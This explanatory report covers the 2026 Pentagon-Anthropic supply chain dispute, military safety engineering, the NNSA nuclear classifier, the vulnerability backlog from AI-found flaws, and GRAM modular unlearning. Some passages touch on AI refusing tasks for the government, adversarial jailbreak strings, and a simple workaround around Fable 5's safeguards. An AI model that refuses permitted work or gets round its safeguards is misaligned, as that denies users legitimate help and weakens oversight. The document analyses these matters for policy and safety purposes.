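The Pentagon argues that armed forces must be able to use their software for "all lawful purposes", because Congress and the courts decide what the military may do and suppliers should not add their own rules. Limits on Claude would also apply to Pentagon contractors that built it into their products. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Michael arguing on CNBC that weapons developers are the supply chain, so a model they can't use puts the chain at risk. He said the company's terms ruled out battlefield management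 and weapons development, which is much broader than the two limits at the centre of the dispute.

The military's experience with Claude partly supports both sides. The military used Anthropic's models in the war with Iran even after the talks had collapsed, so the limits evidently allowed a good deal of military work. But this use also shows how dependent the military had become on one supplier. Michael called that dependence a mistake regardless of the dispute, since any single model might fall behind its competitors.

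Anthropic argues that Congress wrote the supply chain laws to deal with hostile foreign actors, not a domestic company that disagrees with its customer. In its petition to the appeals court, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), it says the Pentagon's reading of the law would give the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. It also says Hegseth gave it no proper notice or chance to respond and was punishing it for its public statements on AI safety. As a result, companies would risk punishment whenever they refused a Pentagon demand, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

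Courts have reached opposite conclusions about the Pentagon's designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk because the Pentagon used two different laws. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains both decisions in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, struck down the designation made under a defence procurement law, ruling that it broke that law and was unconstitutional retaliation against Anthropic for speaking publicly. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. voted two to one to uphold the other designation, made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act.

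The majority in Washington accepted that Claude was "subject to manipulation" by its developer, even though the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter the military's version once it was in use. The judges thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could, in theory, send updates. They also cited occasions when Claude had apparently refused tasks from the government, although Anthropic had since resolved those problems.

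On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The government opposed this on 18 November, saying that the case raised no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) expects the court to agree to rehear it, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The designation was still in force in late November.

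The ruling could discourage some safety work if it stands. Developers commonly train models to refuse dangerous requests, and they usually repair faults found after delivery by issuing updates. The majority treated both practices as signs of the developer's influence over the model, and therefore as reasons for distrust. A military customer has good reason to worry about a supplier that can change its software in wartime. The customer could inspect each update before installing it, but would then receive safety repairs later than civilian customers do.

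The Pentagon replaced Claude quickly. Michael told reporters that by 10 September it had moved about 90 per cent of its classified work, including all of the work on Maven, to other companies' models (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He said that Maven's users liked OpenAI's ChatGPT better than Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than both, but he did not say how the models compared on safety.

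A company's ability to insist on its limits therefore depends on whether it can afford to lose the contract. Anthropic says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in business, but it still raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November. A small company that sells mainly to the armed forces would have found it much harder to refuse.

### What military safety engineering requires

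Someone has to establish that a model is safe enough for a particular military job, no matter who sets the limits on its use. Engineers were doing this for weapons and aircraft long before language models existed. In the United States, they follow a Pentagon standard called MIL-STD-882.

Engineers begin with a hazard analysis, a list of the ways the system could hurt people or destroy equipment. They can use fault trees to trace how each accident might happen. They rate each hazard by severity and likelihood. In the current standard, "catastrophic" includes any accident that could kill someone, and "improbable" means less than one chance in a million over the life of the item.

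They then reduce the risk, preferably by designing out the hazard. If they can't, they add a protective device, then a warning, and rely on training and written procedures only as a last resort. A named official must accept any remaining risk, and greater risks require a more senior official.

The work must also be traceable. For every hazard, an inspector should be able to find the requirement meant to control it, the part of the design that meets the requirement, and the test that confirmed it does. If engineers replace the part, they know which tests to repeat. A safety case is the complete argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular job in a particular setting.

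Engineers can also set a target for how often a safety function may fail when someone needs it. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025) illustrates this with Safety Integrity Levels, a scale from civilian industry. The last column below shows how many independent tests in a row a system would have to pass for engineers to be 95 per cent confident that it meets the loosest target for each level.

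| Level | Permitted failures when needed | Tests without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% to 10% | 29 |
| 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 299 |
| 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 29,956 |

The numbers follow from simple probability. A system that fails 1 per cent of the time would pass 299 tests in a row with a probability of:

0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.05

By this standard, a record like GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve successes in twelve attempts on Zero Energy would not qualify a system for even the lowest level.

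### Khlaaf and West's criticism of AI safety

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argue that AI companies have replaced this kind of engineering with something weaker, a process they call "safety revisionism".

For an engineer, safety means that a system does not cause unacceptable harm in a particular setting. AI companies often use the word to mean that a model follows its developer's intentions or lacks skills that someone could misuse. Khlaaf and West object that a targeting system could do what its developers intended and still kill the wrong people. They compare general tests of AI models to certifying every type of vehicle with a single test. Aviation authorities approve a specific design against specific requirements. Good results on puzzles are little evidence that a model can help choose targets.

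Khlaaf and West also criticise the documents that AI companies call safety cases. Some are meant to show, for example, that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe". Khlaaf and West point out that the companies define neither the catastrophe nor an acceptable probability, so no test could show whether the claim is true. Engineers would normally start from a level of risk that society had agreed to accept. Chauncey Starr, an American nuclear engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project, proposed such a limit for nuclear power: 100 deaths a year per million people. Starr thought that technical experts in a democracy should measure risks and let others decide which to accept, whereas Khlaaf and West accuse AI companies of doing both.

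Their main military example is Israel's use of AI in Gaza. They cite reports that Israeli forces relied on AI to transcribe and translate intercepted conversations, although such models are less accurate in Arabic than in English. Another program estimated how many civilians were in an area from mobile phone signals, and so missed children without phones and anyone whose battery had run out. When one program's output feeds into the next, errors accumulate. If four steps are each right 95 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, all four are right only 81 per cent of the time:

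0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81

Khlaaf and West also worry about commercial models as a supply chain risk, but for a different reason from the Pentagon's. They argue that the military's models are not separate enough from the public ones, so an enemy who tampers with a commercial model's training data could affect both.

Khlaaf and West warn that low safety standards can spread between military and civilian channels, just as safety techniques can. Military and civilian safety standards have long influenced each other. Once the armed forces accept an unreliable model for life-and-death decisions, police forces and power companies may find it easier to do the same. Khlaaf and West do not give a case in which this has already happened with AI.

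Later evidence has weakened part of their argument. In 2025 they described fears about the capabilities of AI models as speculative, and wrote that the underlying technology could not solve problems unlike those in its training data. In 2026 testers watched models take over realistic networks with techniques the testers had not seen before. A skill that criminals can misuse is dangerous even if it does not fit an engineer's definition of a hazard, so capability tests are worth having. They serve a different purpose from a hazard analysis, and a defence ministry that buys a model for targeting needs both.

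### The costs of strict standards and slow adoption

A defender of the companies could reply that the older methods do not suit general-purpose models. Hazard analysis works best when engineers know what a system is for, but a language model accepts almost any request, so nobody can list everything that might go wrong. Relying on the test counts in the table also means assuming that the tests resemble real use, which is hard to arrange for a future war against an enemy who will try to confuse the system.

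MIL-STD-882 makes an exception for software and sets no failure rate, because engineers can rarely calculate the probability that a program will fail. It requires more thorough checking where an error would be more serious or where the software acts with less human control. For the riskiest programs, this includes examining the code. But a language model's code reveals little about its behaviour, which depends on billions of numbers learned in training.

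Khlaaf and West accept that new hazards require engineers to adapt their methods. They also insist that engineers should assess a model as part of a complete system with a definite job, which makes the problem more manageable. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model misidentifies 2 per cent of the vehicles in a set of images, and that a human analyst catches 99 per cent of its mistakes. The system as a whole then fails in:

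0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002

That is 0.02 per cent of cases, which would meet level 3. If the analyst is tired or trusts the machine too much, and catches only 40 per cent of the mistakes, the system fails in 1.2 per cent of cases with the same model and drops to level 1. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Military Times that troops need to recognise when not to delegate a decision to a machine, rather than defaulting to its judgement.

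The other reply, from Hegseth, is that delay also has victims. Michael says that the best AI model changes every month, so a year-long review would approve something obsolete, as happened with Windows NT under the Orange Book. One official told Vincent they could do as much in 20 minutes with Claude at home as in four hours on the Pentagon's own systems, which had fewer features. If the tool repairs software flaws or detects incoming missiles, slow approval leaves people exposed.

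The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) thinks the Pentagon tests weapons too slowly. In a December 2025 report, it compared the department's policies with those of companies that bring complex products to market quickly. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Gaps in DOD Testing Policies*, these companies involve testers from the start, test repeatedly as the design changes and keep asking users for feedback. The Pentagon's policies for its most expensive programmes mostly did not require these practices. The department accepted seven of the GAO's 13 recommendations in full and five in part.

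All of these practices require at least as much testing, by testers who are available early and often, but the Responsible AI Division had seven empty posts. The aircraft warning systems are also weak support for Hegseth's argument, because in 1994 the Air Force delayed safety equipment for aircraft it had never been slow to fly.

The Pentagon could apply the strict methods only where mistakes would be serious. A model that drafts personnel evaluations hardly needs a hazard analysis, because an officer can read each draft and correct it. If the same model helps to identify targets in Maven, it needs a full hazard analysis, and the analysis must be repeated when the Pentagon replaces the model with a competitor's. The Pentagon did replace it in 2026, within months of the dispute with Anthropic, and has not said publicly whether anyone repeated the analysis.

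## Publishing safeguards while holding back capabilities

In 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon disputed who may limit what a model does. A year earlier, Anthropic had built one such limit with another part of the US government that holds military secrets. That limit is a small working example of the split route, in which developers share a safeguard but restrict the capability it guards against.

### A filter built from classified knowledge

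The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the US Energy Department, maintains American nuclear weapons. Its specialists know which questions a bomb-maker would need answered, but the law forbids them to share much of this with people without clearance. Anthropic could see what people asked its model Claude, but lacked the expertise to judge which nuclear questions were dangerous.

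The two began working together in April 2024. As Anthropic describes it, NNSA staff spent a year attacking Claude in a secure environment to see what it would reveal. They then wrote a list of risk indicators, signs that separate a worrying conversation about weapons from a harmless one about power stations or medicine. The list's classification level allowed them to share it with Anthropic, whose staff used it to build a classifier.

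Testing the classifier raised the secrecy problem again, because the NNSA could not share classified examples and Anthropic did not want to share its users' conversations. Anthropic instead generated more than 300 artificial conversations from examples the NNSA provided, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The NNSA checked the classifier's results, Anthropic adjusted the classifier, and they repeated the process. Anthropic announced the result on 21 August 2025, as Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported.

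In the preliminary test, the classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the concerning conversations and flagged none of the harmless ones, so that 96.2 per cent of its verdicts were right. These figures reveal something about the test itself. If every error was a missed threat, the share of test conversations that were concerning must have been:

(1 − 0.962) ÷ (1 − 0.948) ≈ 0.73

Real traffic differs greatly from the test set, because hardly anyone who asks about nuclear physics wants a bomb. And if only about 80 of the test conversations were harmless, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 3.6 per cent even if the classifier flagged none of them. As a hypothetical example, if the rate is 1 per cent and 10 in every 100,000 nuclear conversations are concerning, the classifier would catch nine or ten of those and raise about 1,000 false alarms.

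Something like this happened on a small scale. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier flagged people who were only discussing the news. Anthropic caught these errors with a second system that summarises several flagged conversations together, which supplies the missing context. The classifier also flagged Anthropic's testers, who were trying to extract dangerous answers and did not know it was running.

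Anthropic said it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could build similar filters with the NNSA. It offered mainly a method, so another company would presumably still need the NNSA's time, and it is unclear how many have asked for it. The wait for other developers, *s*, therefore depends partly on how many companies the NNSA can work with at once. Anthropic waited about 16 months from the start of the partnership to the announcement.

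Anthropic's engineers have the indicators but not all the classified knowledge behind them. Feynman saw a similar problem at Oak Ridge, where an Army colonel wanted to give staff the safety rules without the physics. The engineers might not notice if a bomb-maker found a line of questioning that the list of indicators did not cover, so they need the NNSA to keep the list up to date.

Nuclear weapons are also an unusually easy subject to restrict, because a reactor engineer or a cancer doctor can work for a lifetime without asking how to make a warhead. In computer security, defenders and attackers ask for the same things. *‘Dangerous’ AI Models Are Coming No Matter What* quotes Anthropic's acknowledgment, when it launched Mythos 5 and Fable 5, that "the same queries" that help security professionals could be dangerous in the wrong hands. A filter based only on the question cannot separate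 the two groups, so a developer has to consider who is asking.

### Early access and the repair backlog

Anthropic did this in April 2026, when it gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders before anyone else. Besides its partners' work on their own products, Anthropic used the model to search open-source software, which anyone can read and which volunteers often maintain. This part of the project has public figures. Openwall (2026), a security site, reproduced some of the May figures, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for November:

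| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by the models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched by maintainers | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

In the 164 days between the two counts, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. At that pace, clearing the November backlog would take nearly four years, even if Anthropic reported nothing more:

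4,458 ÷ (532 ÷ 164) ≈ 1,374 days

This probably overstates the danger, because many of the reports may not describe real or serious flaws. Anthropic sent 3,225 of them to maintainers without the usual outside check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for everything. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), 19 of the first 34 he assessed were not vulnerabilities, and six were real but of low severity. Outside security firms confirmed 94.2 per cent of the findings they reviewed, but had reviewed only about a sixth of the candidates.

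Critics of the project cite fewer repairs, with VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counting 217, only 15 of them added since early September. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, attributes the difference to counting methods. VulnCheck counted the entries that Anthropic's public ledger marks as fixed, while the figure of 629 includes every reported flaw for which a maintainer has released a repair. The larger figure measures repairs better. VulnCheck sells data about software flaws and Anthropic sells the model that finds them, so neither is neutral. On either count, most of the reported flaws have no known patch.

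Flaws take time to fix mostly because of the human work involved. Before reporting a flaw, someone has to reproduce it, judge how serious it is, check whether a fix already exists and write an explanation. The maintainer then has to design a repair that doesn't break anything else. In May, Anthropic reported that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and that some maintainers had asked it to slow down.

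Code owners with paid staff repaired flaws much faster. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Companies that used a less capable Anthropic model on their own software patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, over three times as many as open-source maintainers had patched from Anthropic's reports by November. For open-source software, giving maintainers more money and people would probably shorten *s* more than another few months of exclusive access to the model. Anthropic has partnered with Alpha-Omega, an open-source security project, to help maintainers process the reports.

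A large store of unrepaired flaws is itself a risk. When the project began, Nick Reese of New York University said in IT Brew's *Security pros see Anthropic’s AI assistance as boost for bug fixers—mostly* (2026) that spies and criminals would want to steal it, calling it "a big target." Anthropic's ledger shows one way to be open about such a store without revealing the flaws. For each flaw, the company publishes a hash, a string of characters calculated from the details. Nobody can practically work out the flaw from its hash, but once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can recalculate the hash to confirm that the company has not altered them.

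The ledger may also show that other people are rediscovering the flaws. By VulnCheck's count, the number of entries marked as duplicates rose from two in early September to about 1,670 in November. VulnCheck attributes the increase to other people finding and fixing flaws while Anthropic's reports wait in a queue. If so, the flaws were not staying secret for long. But such a sudden increase could also come from a change in record-keeping, and some duplicates may be flaws that Anthropic's own models found twice.

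Attackers do not seem to have benefited much so far. VulnCheck tracked 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic and knew of only two that anyone had exploited. This could mean that defenders used their head start well, that few of the flaws were useful to attackers, or that some attacks have gone unnoticed.

How much Anthropic was holding back is also debatable. The security company AISLE gave eight other models the piece of code containing one of Mythos Preview's showcase discoveries, a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. All eight spotted it, including a small open model that costs almost nothing to run, according to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*. But AISLE had already picked out the relevant code, which is a large part of the work. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, went further and rejected the claim that Mythos is better than other models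 at finding flaws.

Finding a flaw is only half of the capability, though. In SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming*, Drew Dennison of the security company Semgrep said in July that Mythos's real achievement was turning a suspicion into a working attack, and that no open-weight model came close. A month later, GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks. The split route could be refined by giving everyone tools that find flaws and only vetted users tools that exploit them. But maintainers need working attacks too, because they are short of time and a demonstration is the quickest proof that a report is worth reading.

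### When a safeguard gives away the capability

Whether publication protects people depends heavily on the field. Shevlane and Dafoe explain that publishing software flaws usually protects people because a programmer can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and users can receive it automatically. The backlog at open-source projects shows that AI has made it harder for programmers to write patches quickly enough, but patches still remove flaws completely and can still reach users automatically.

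Research on dangerous viruses is different because a paper that explains how to make a new virus helps defenders only if they can develop a vaccine or treatment, and for some viruses every attempt has failed. Scientists have studied HIV for decades and still have no vaccine. Even when a vaccine works, defenders have to test it, manufacture it and persuade people to take it. During those months or years, attackers already know how to make the virus. Biologists could still publish purely protective work, such as a better design for air filters, because it doesn't explain how to make a virus.

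AI falls somewhere between the two fields, because many of its misuses exploit people's habits. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. The criminals exploited people's habit of recognising one another by voice, which nobody can change quickly. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing harms security more than it helps in a significant share of AI research, and that this happens more often than in computer security. Their 2020 conclusion does not account for the other benefits of openness, such as scientific progress.

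They also use the term transferability for how easily defensive knowledge becomes offensive. One example is Grover, a model that University of Washington researchers built in 2019 to write and detect fake news. When the researchers removed the articles that Grover's detector could recognise, the remaining articles were harder to detect. A propagandist with a copy of the detector could do the same, which is a reason to offer a filter as a service and keep the filter private. The nuclear classifier is offered this way, so users encounter its verdicts but cannot download it.

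Some safeguards can become dangerous when reversed. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, had software that designed possible medicines and penalized any that were likely to be toxic. For a conference on chemical weapons, its scientists changed the software to reward toxicity instead. In under six hours it proposed about 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX. The software only predicted toxicity and did not make anything, but the experiment showed that a method for avoiding toxic molecules can also be used to find them. The company described the experiment in 2022 and withheld some details.

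A safety technique can also make a model more capable in general. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed how to train AI systems on people's judgements of their behaviour, partly to make the systems do what people intend. OpenAI later applied the method to language models and reported in 2022 that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. The method made the model more useful as well as better behaved, and OpenAI released ChatGPT later that year. Publishing the method helped other developers align their models but also gave them a reason to build and sell more of them.

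Research that tests safeguards necessarily reveals weaknesses. In 2023, researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and other institutions published a method for automatically generating strings of text that made chatbots from several companies answer harmful requests. Publication made the method available to attackers as well as to developers testing their defences. Developers can quickly block a particular string, but removing the underlying weakness is much harder.

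A more ambitious approach builds the split into the model. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes GRAM, a method Anthropic tested with the company AE Studio. Engineers add groups of extra neurons, called modules, to every layer of the model, with one module for each dangerous subject. When the model trains on a text about virology, only the virology module changes. Knowledge of virology therefore collects in that module, which the developer can delete later. With four modules, each on or off, a single training run produces 2⁴ = 16 versions of the model.

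Deleting a module worked about as well as never training the model on the subject, and it didn't hurt general performance. An attacker could not easily restore the knowledge by training the reduced model on a small amount of dangerous text. When the researchers instead tried to make an ordinary model "unlearn" a subject after training, a little further training brought the knowledge back. In principle, a developer could keep the complete model for vetted laboratories and publish a version without the dangerous modules.

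GRAM is still far from practical use. The largest model in the experiments had 5 billion parameters, compared with about 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3, and the tests measured how well the models predicted text rather than how well they performed tasks. Anthropic has not used the method in any of its products, and it warns that some dangerous skills may be too entangled with general knowledge to remove. Hacking seems likely to be one of them, because a model that understands a program well enough to repair it probably understands much about how to break it.

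### What restriction can buy

Even if a dangerous capability cannot stay restricted for long, governments and developers can try to limit who obtains it in the meantime. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed treating advanced AI somewhat like nuclear material to keep terrorists from obtaining a catastrophic capability. Governments would track the most advanced chips, developers would guard their models' weights against theft, and models would carry safeguards against misuse.

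Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), accepts the danger but thinks holding back capabilities cannot work for more than a few years. Training the best model keeps getting more expensive, but the cost of matching any fixed level of ability falls quickly. A skill that first required an enormous computing cluster may run on a good home computer a couple of years later. Toner compares this to a world in which bombs needed less uranium each year, until inspectors had to watch everyone with a large plot of land because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

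The Knight First Amendment Institute points out that nuclear non-proliferation has required international inspections, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. It was enforceable partly because every bomb depends on enriched uranium, which is hard to make. AI has a similar bottleneck only at the frontier, where training requires huge numbers of advanced chips.

Toner calls the time before a capability becomes widely available an "adaptation buffer". In that time, governments and companies know what criminals will soon be able to do and can prepare, for example by training the staff of power and water companies, stockpiling protective equipment or improving outbreak detection. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, by Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), similarly urges work to reduce the harm a capability does once it has spread, because controlling its spread gets harder as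 more developers can build it.

The buffer is roughly *c* in the safeguard lead, and it helps only if people use it to shorten *s*. Toner suggests lengthening the buffer through modest restrictions, such as delaying the release of open-weight models, or by predicting a capability before any model has it, so that preparation starts early. In an invented example, if open models trail by five months and testers can predict a capability four months ahead, defenders have nine months instead of five. Publishing forecasts suits the split route because hospitals can use them to learn what to prepare for without criminals gaining instructions for an attack.

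Toner admits that the buffer may be too short, especially if several dangers arrive at once, and limits the argument to misuse by people. It does not cover the risk of humans losing control of an AI system, or competition between states over who has the most advanced one. People who worry mainly about those problems have a stronger reason to restrict the frontier itself, and some of them want a government to take over its development.

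### Who should see what

Proposals for organising frontier AI differ in how they divide access:

| Design | Who sees the model and how it works | Who sees the safety findings |
|---|---|---|
| Classified national project | Cleared staff | Cleared staff, and others if officials agree |
| International civilian laboratory | Staff from member countries | Anyone, if the founding agreement requires it |
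| Open development | Anyone | Anyone |
| Private laboratories under government requirements | Company staff and some officials, while customers can use the model | Whoever the company and the government choose |

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a national AI project in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He argued that AI would soon decide the military balance, that start-ups could not protect it from Chinese spies, and that only a government could provide the necessary security. The argument also concerns safety, because a country with a two-year lead can pause for six months to fix a dangerous model, which a country with a two-month lead may feel unable to do. In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project.

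Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang favour strict controls on terrorists' access but oppose such a project because of how rivals would react. China would see the United States trying to build a decisive weapon and would be unlikely to wait for it to succeed. It could sabotage the project with cyberattacks or, in an extreme case, bomb the data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect the threat of sabotage to deter any state from trying to dominate the others through AI. This is uncertain because deterrence depends on each side knowing how far the other has got, which secrecy makes harder to judge.

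Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, examined whether Western countries should merge their AI efforts into a single project. They found the effects on racing and security unclear. A merger would end competition between American companies but might alarm China into moving faster. One site is easier to guard than several, but it is also a more valuable target. They were more confident that a single project would concentrate power, since whoever controlled it would have no domestic competitor. On balance, they leaned against merging.

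Secrecy would also limit how much the project could improve safety elsewhere. Wartime secrecy orders mainly hurt companies without government connections, and a classified AI project would leave most of the world's developers in that position. They would keep building models a few months behind the project, without its safety findings. A national project could follow the NNSA's example and release safeguards in a form outsiders can use, but officials would have to require this from the start.

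The American government now has an AI programme that it compares to the Manhattan Project, but it is much more open. President Trump created the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025, and the Energy Department runs it. The programme aims to speed up science by connecting the department's 17 national laboratories, their supercomputers and their data to AI models. POWER's *DOE Details 26 Genesis Mission AI Challenges* reports that 10 of its first 26 research challenges concerned nuclear systems, from making civilian reactors cheaper to modernising the National Nuclear Security Administration. The programme therefore serves both civilian and military research under a civilian department.

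Companies supply the frontier models. The Energy Department signed non-binding agreements with 24 organisations in December 2025, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* describes a demonstration in which a researcher picks a model, generates a key and starts work without waiting for a purchase contract. The department announced 278 awards to teams from 342 institutions, which also get access to the platform. It plans to open parts of the platform to other qualified researchers and companies.

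FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funking* reports that about 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion to the mission, and companies have contributed another $2.5 billion in forms such as computing time and access to models. Both houses of Congress rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office, and a Senate draft would provide up to about $468 million. The largest technology companies spend far more on infrastructure, so the Genesis Mission is in no position to take over frontier AI development. But it brings AI companies into regular contact with the weapons laboratories, the kind of contact that led to the nuclear classifier.

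An international AI laboratory would avoid some of the alarm that a national project might cause. Advocates of the idea often point to CERN, the European physics laboratory founded in 1954, whose convention rules out military work and requires it to publish its results. If the leading countries all belonged to a similar AI laboratory, none would need to fear that another was secretly pulling ahead. Safety researchers from every member country could examine the same models, and the laboratory could publish safeguards without first considering whether they would help a rival.

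CERN can publish everything because its discoveries about particles have no obvious use as weapons. An international AI laboratory would have to keep some results back, and each new member would add people who could leak them. It would also need the leading countries to join. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority to control the dangerous parts of nuclear technology, but wanted to keep its own bombs until the system was working, and the Soviet Union refused. Similarly, a country that is ahead in AI has reason to delay giving up its lead, and its rivals have reason to distrust it.

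Advocates of open development worry less about the models themselves than about a few institutions controlling them. Anyone can study an open-weight model, adapt it for defence and keep using it whatever a government decides. By contrast, Anthropic's customers lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 overnight under the June 2026 export controls. In early autumn the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had been open from April, because GLM-5.3 had reached a similar level and little had changed.

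The following weeks tested that view. Security researchers disclosed so many critical flaws that people began to talk about "Black October", and emergency response teams were overstretched. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by the argument but is nervous about it and regrets the word "fine". Lambert now expects an expensive period in which the software industry learns to work differently, but not a collapse. The main objection to openness is still that nobody can recall a released model, which would matter most if a model turned out to help with a virus.

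For now, the United States mostly relies on private laboratories under government requirements. This keeps the customers who pay for the research and lets many outsiders test the safeguards. One of those outsiders found the weakness that led to the June controls. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, reports that Amazon had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards, and that Anthropic described the workaround as simple and similar to those for other public models.

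However, the requirements are improvised. The government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners, and OpenAI replied that this should not become the normal way to release a model. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he did not like the government choosing a company's customers. Developers may struggle to plan a staged release if they cannot predict the rules, and an official who picks the first users may favour friends over the hospitals and utilities that most need protection.

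When the Commerce Department lifted the controls, it said Anthropic had agreed in return to look for and address security risks in its models, work with the government on release standards, and report malicious activity to the government, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The reported terms do not mention telling other developers how to repair the same weakness. The government could add that condition without revealing anything about how the models work.
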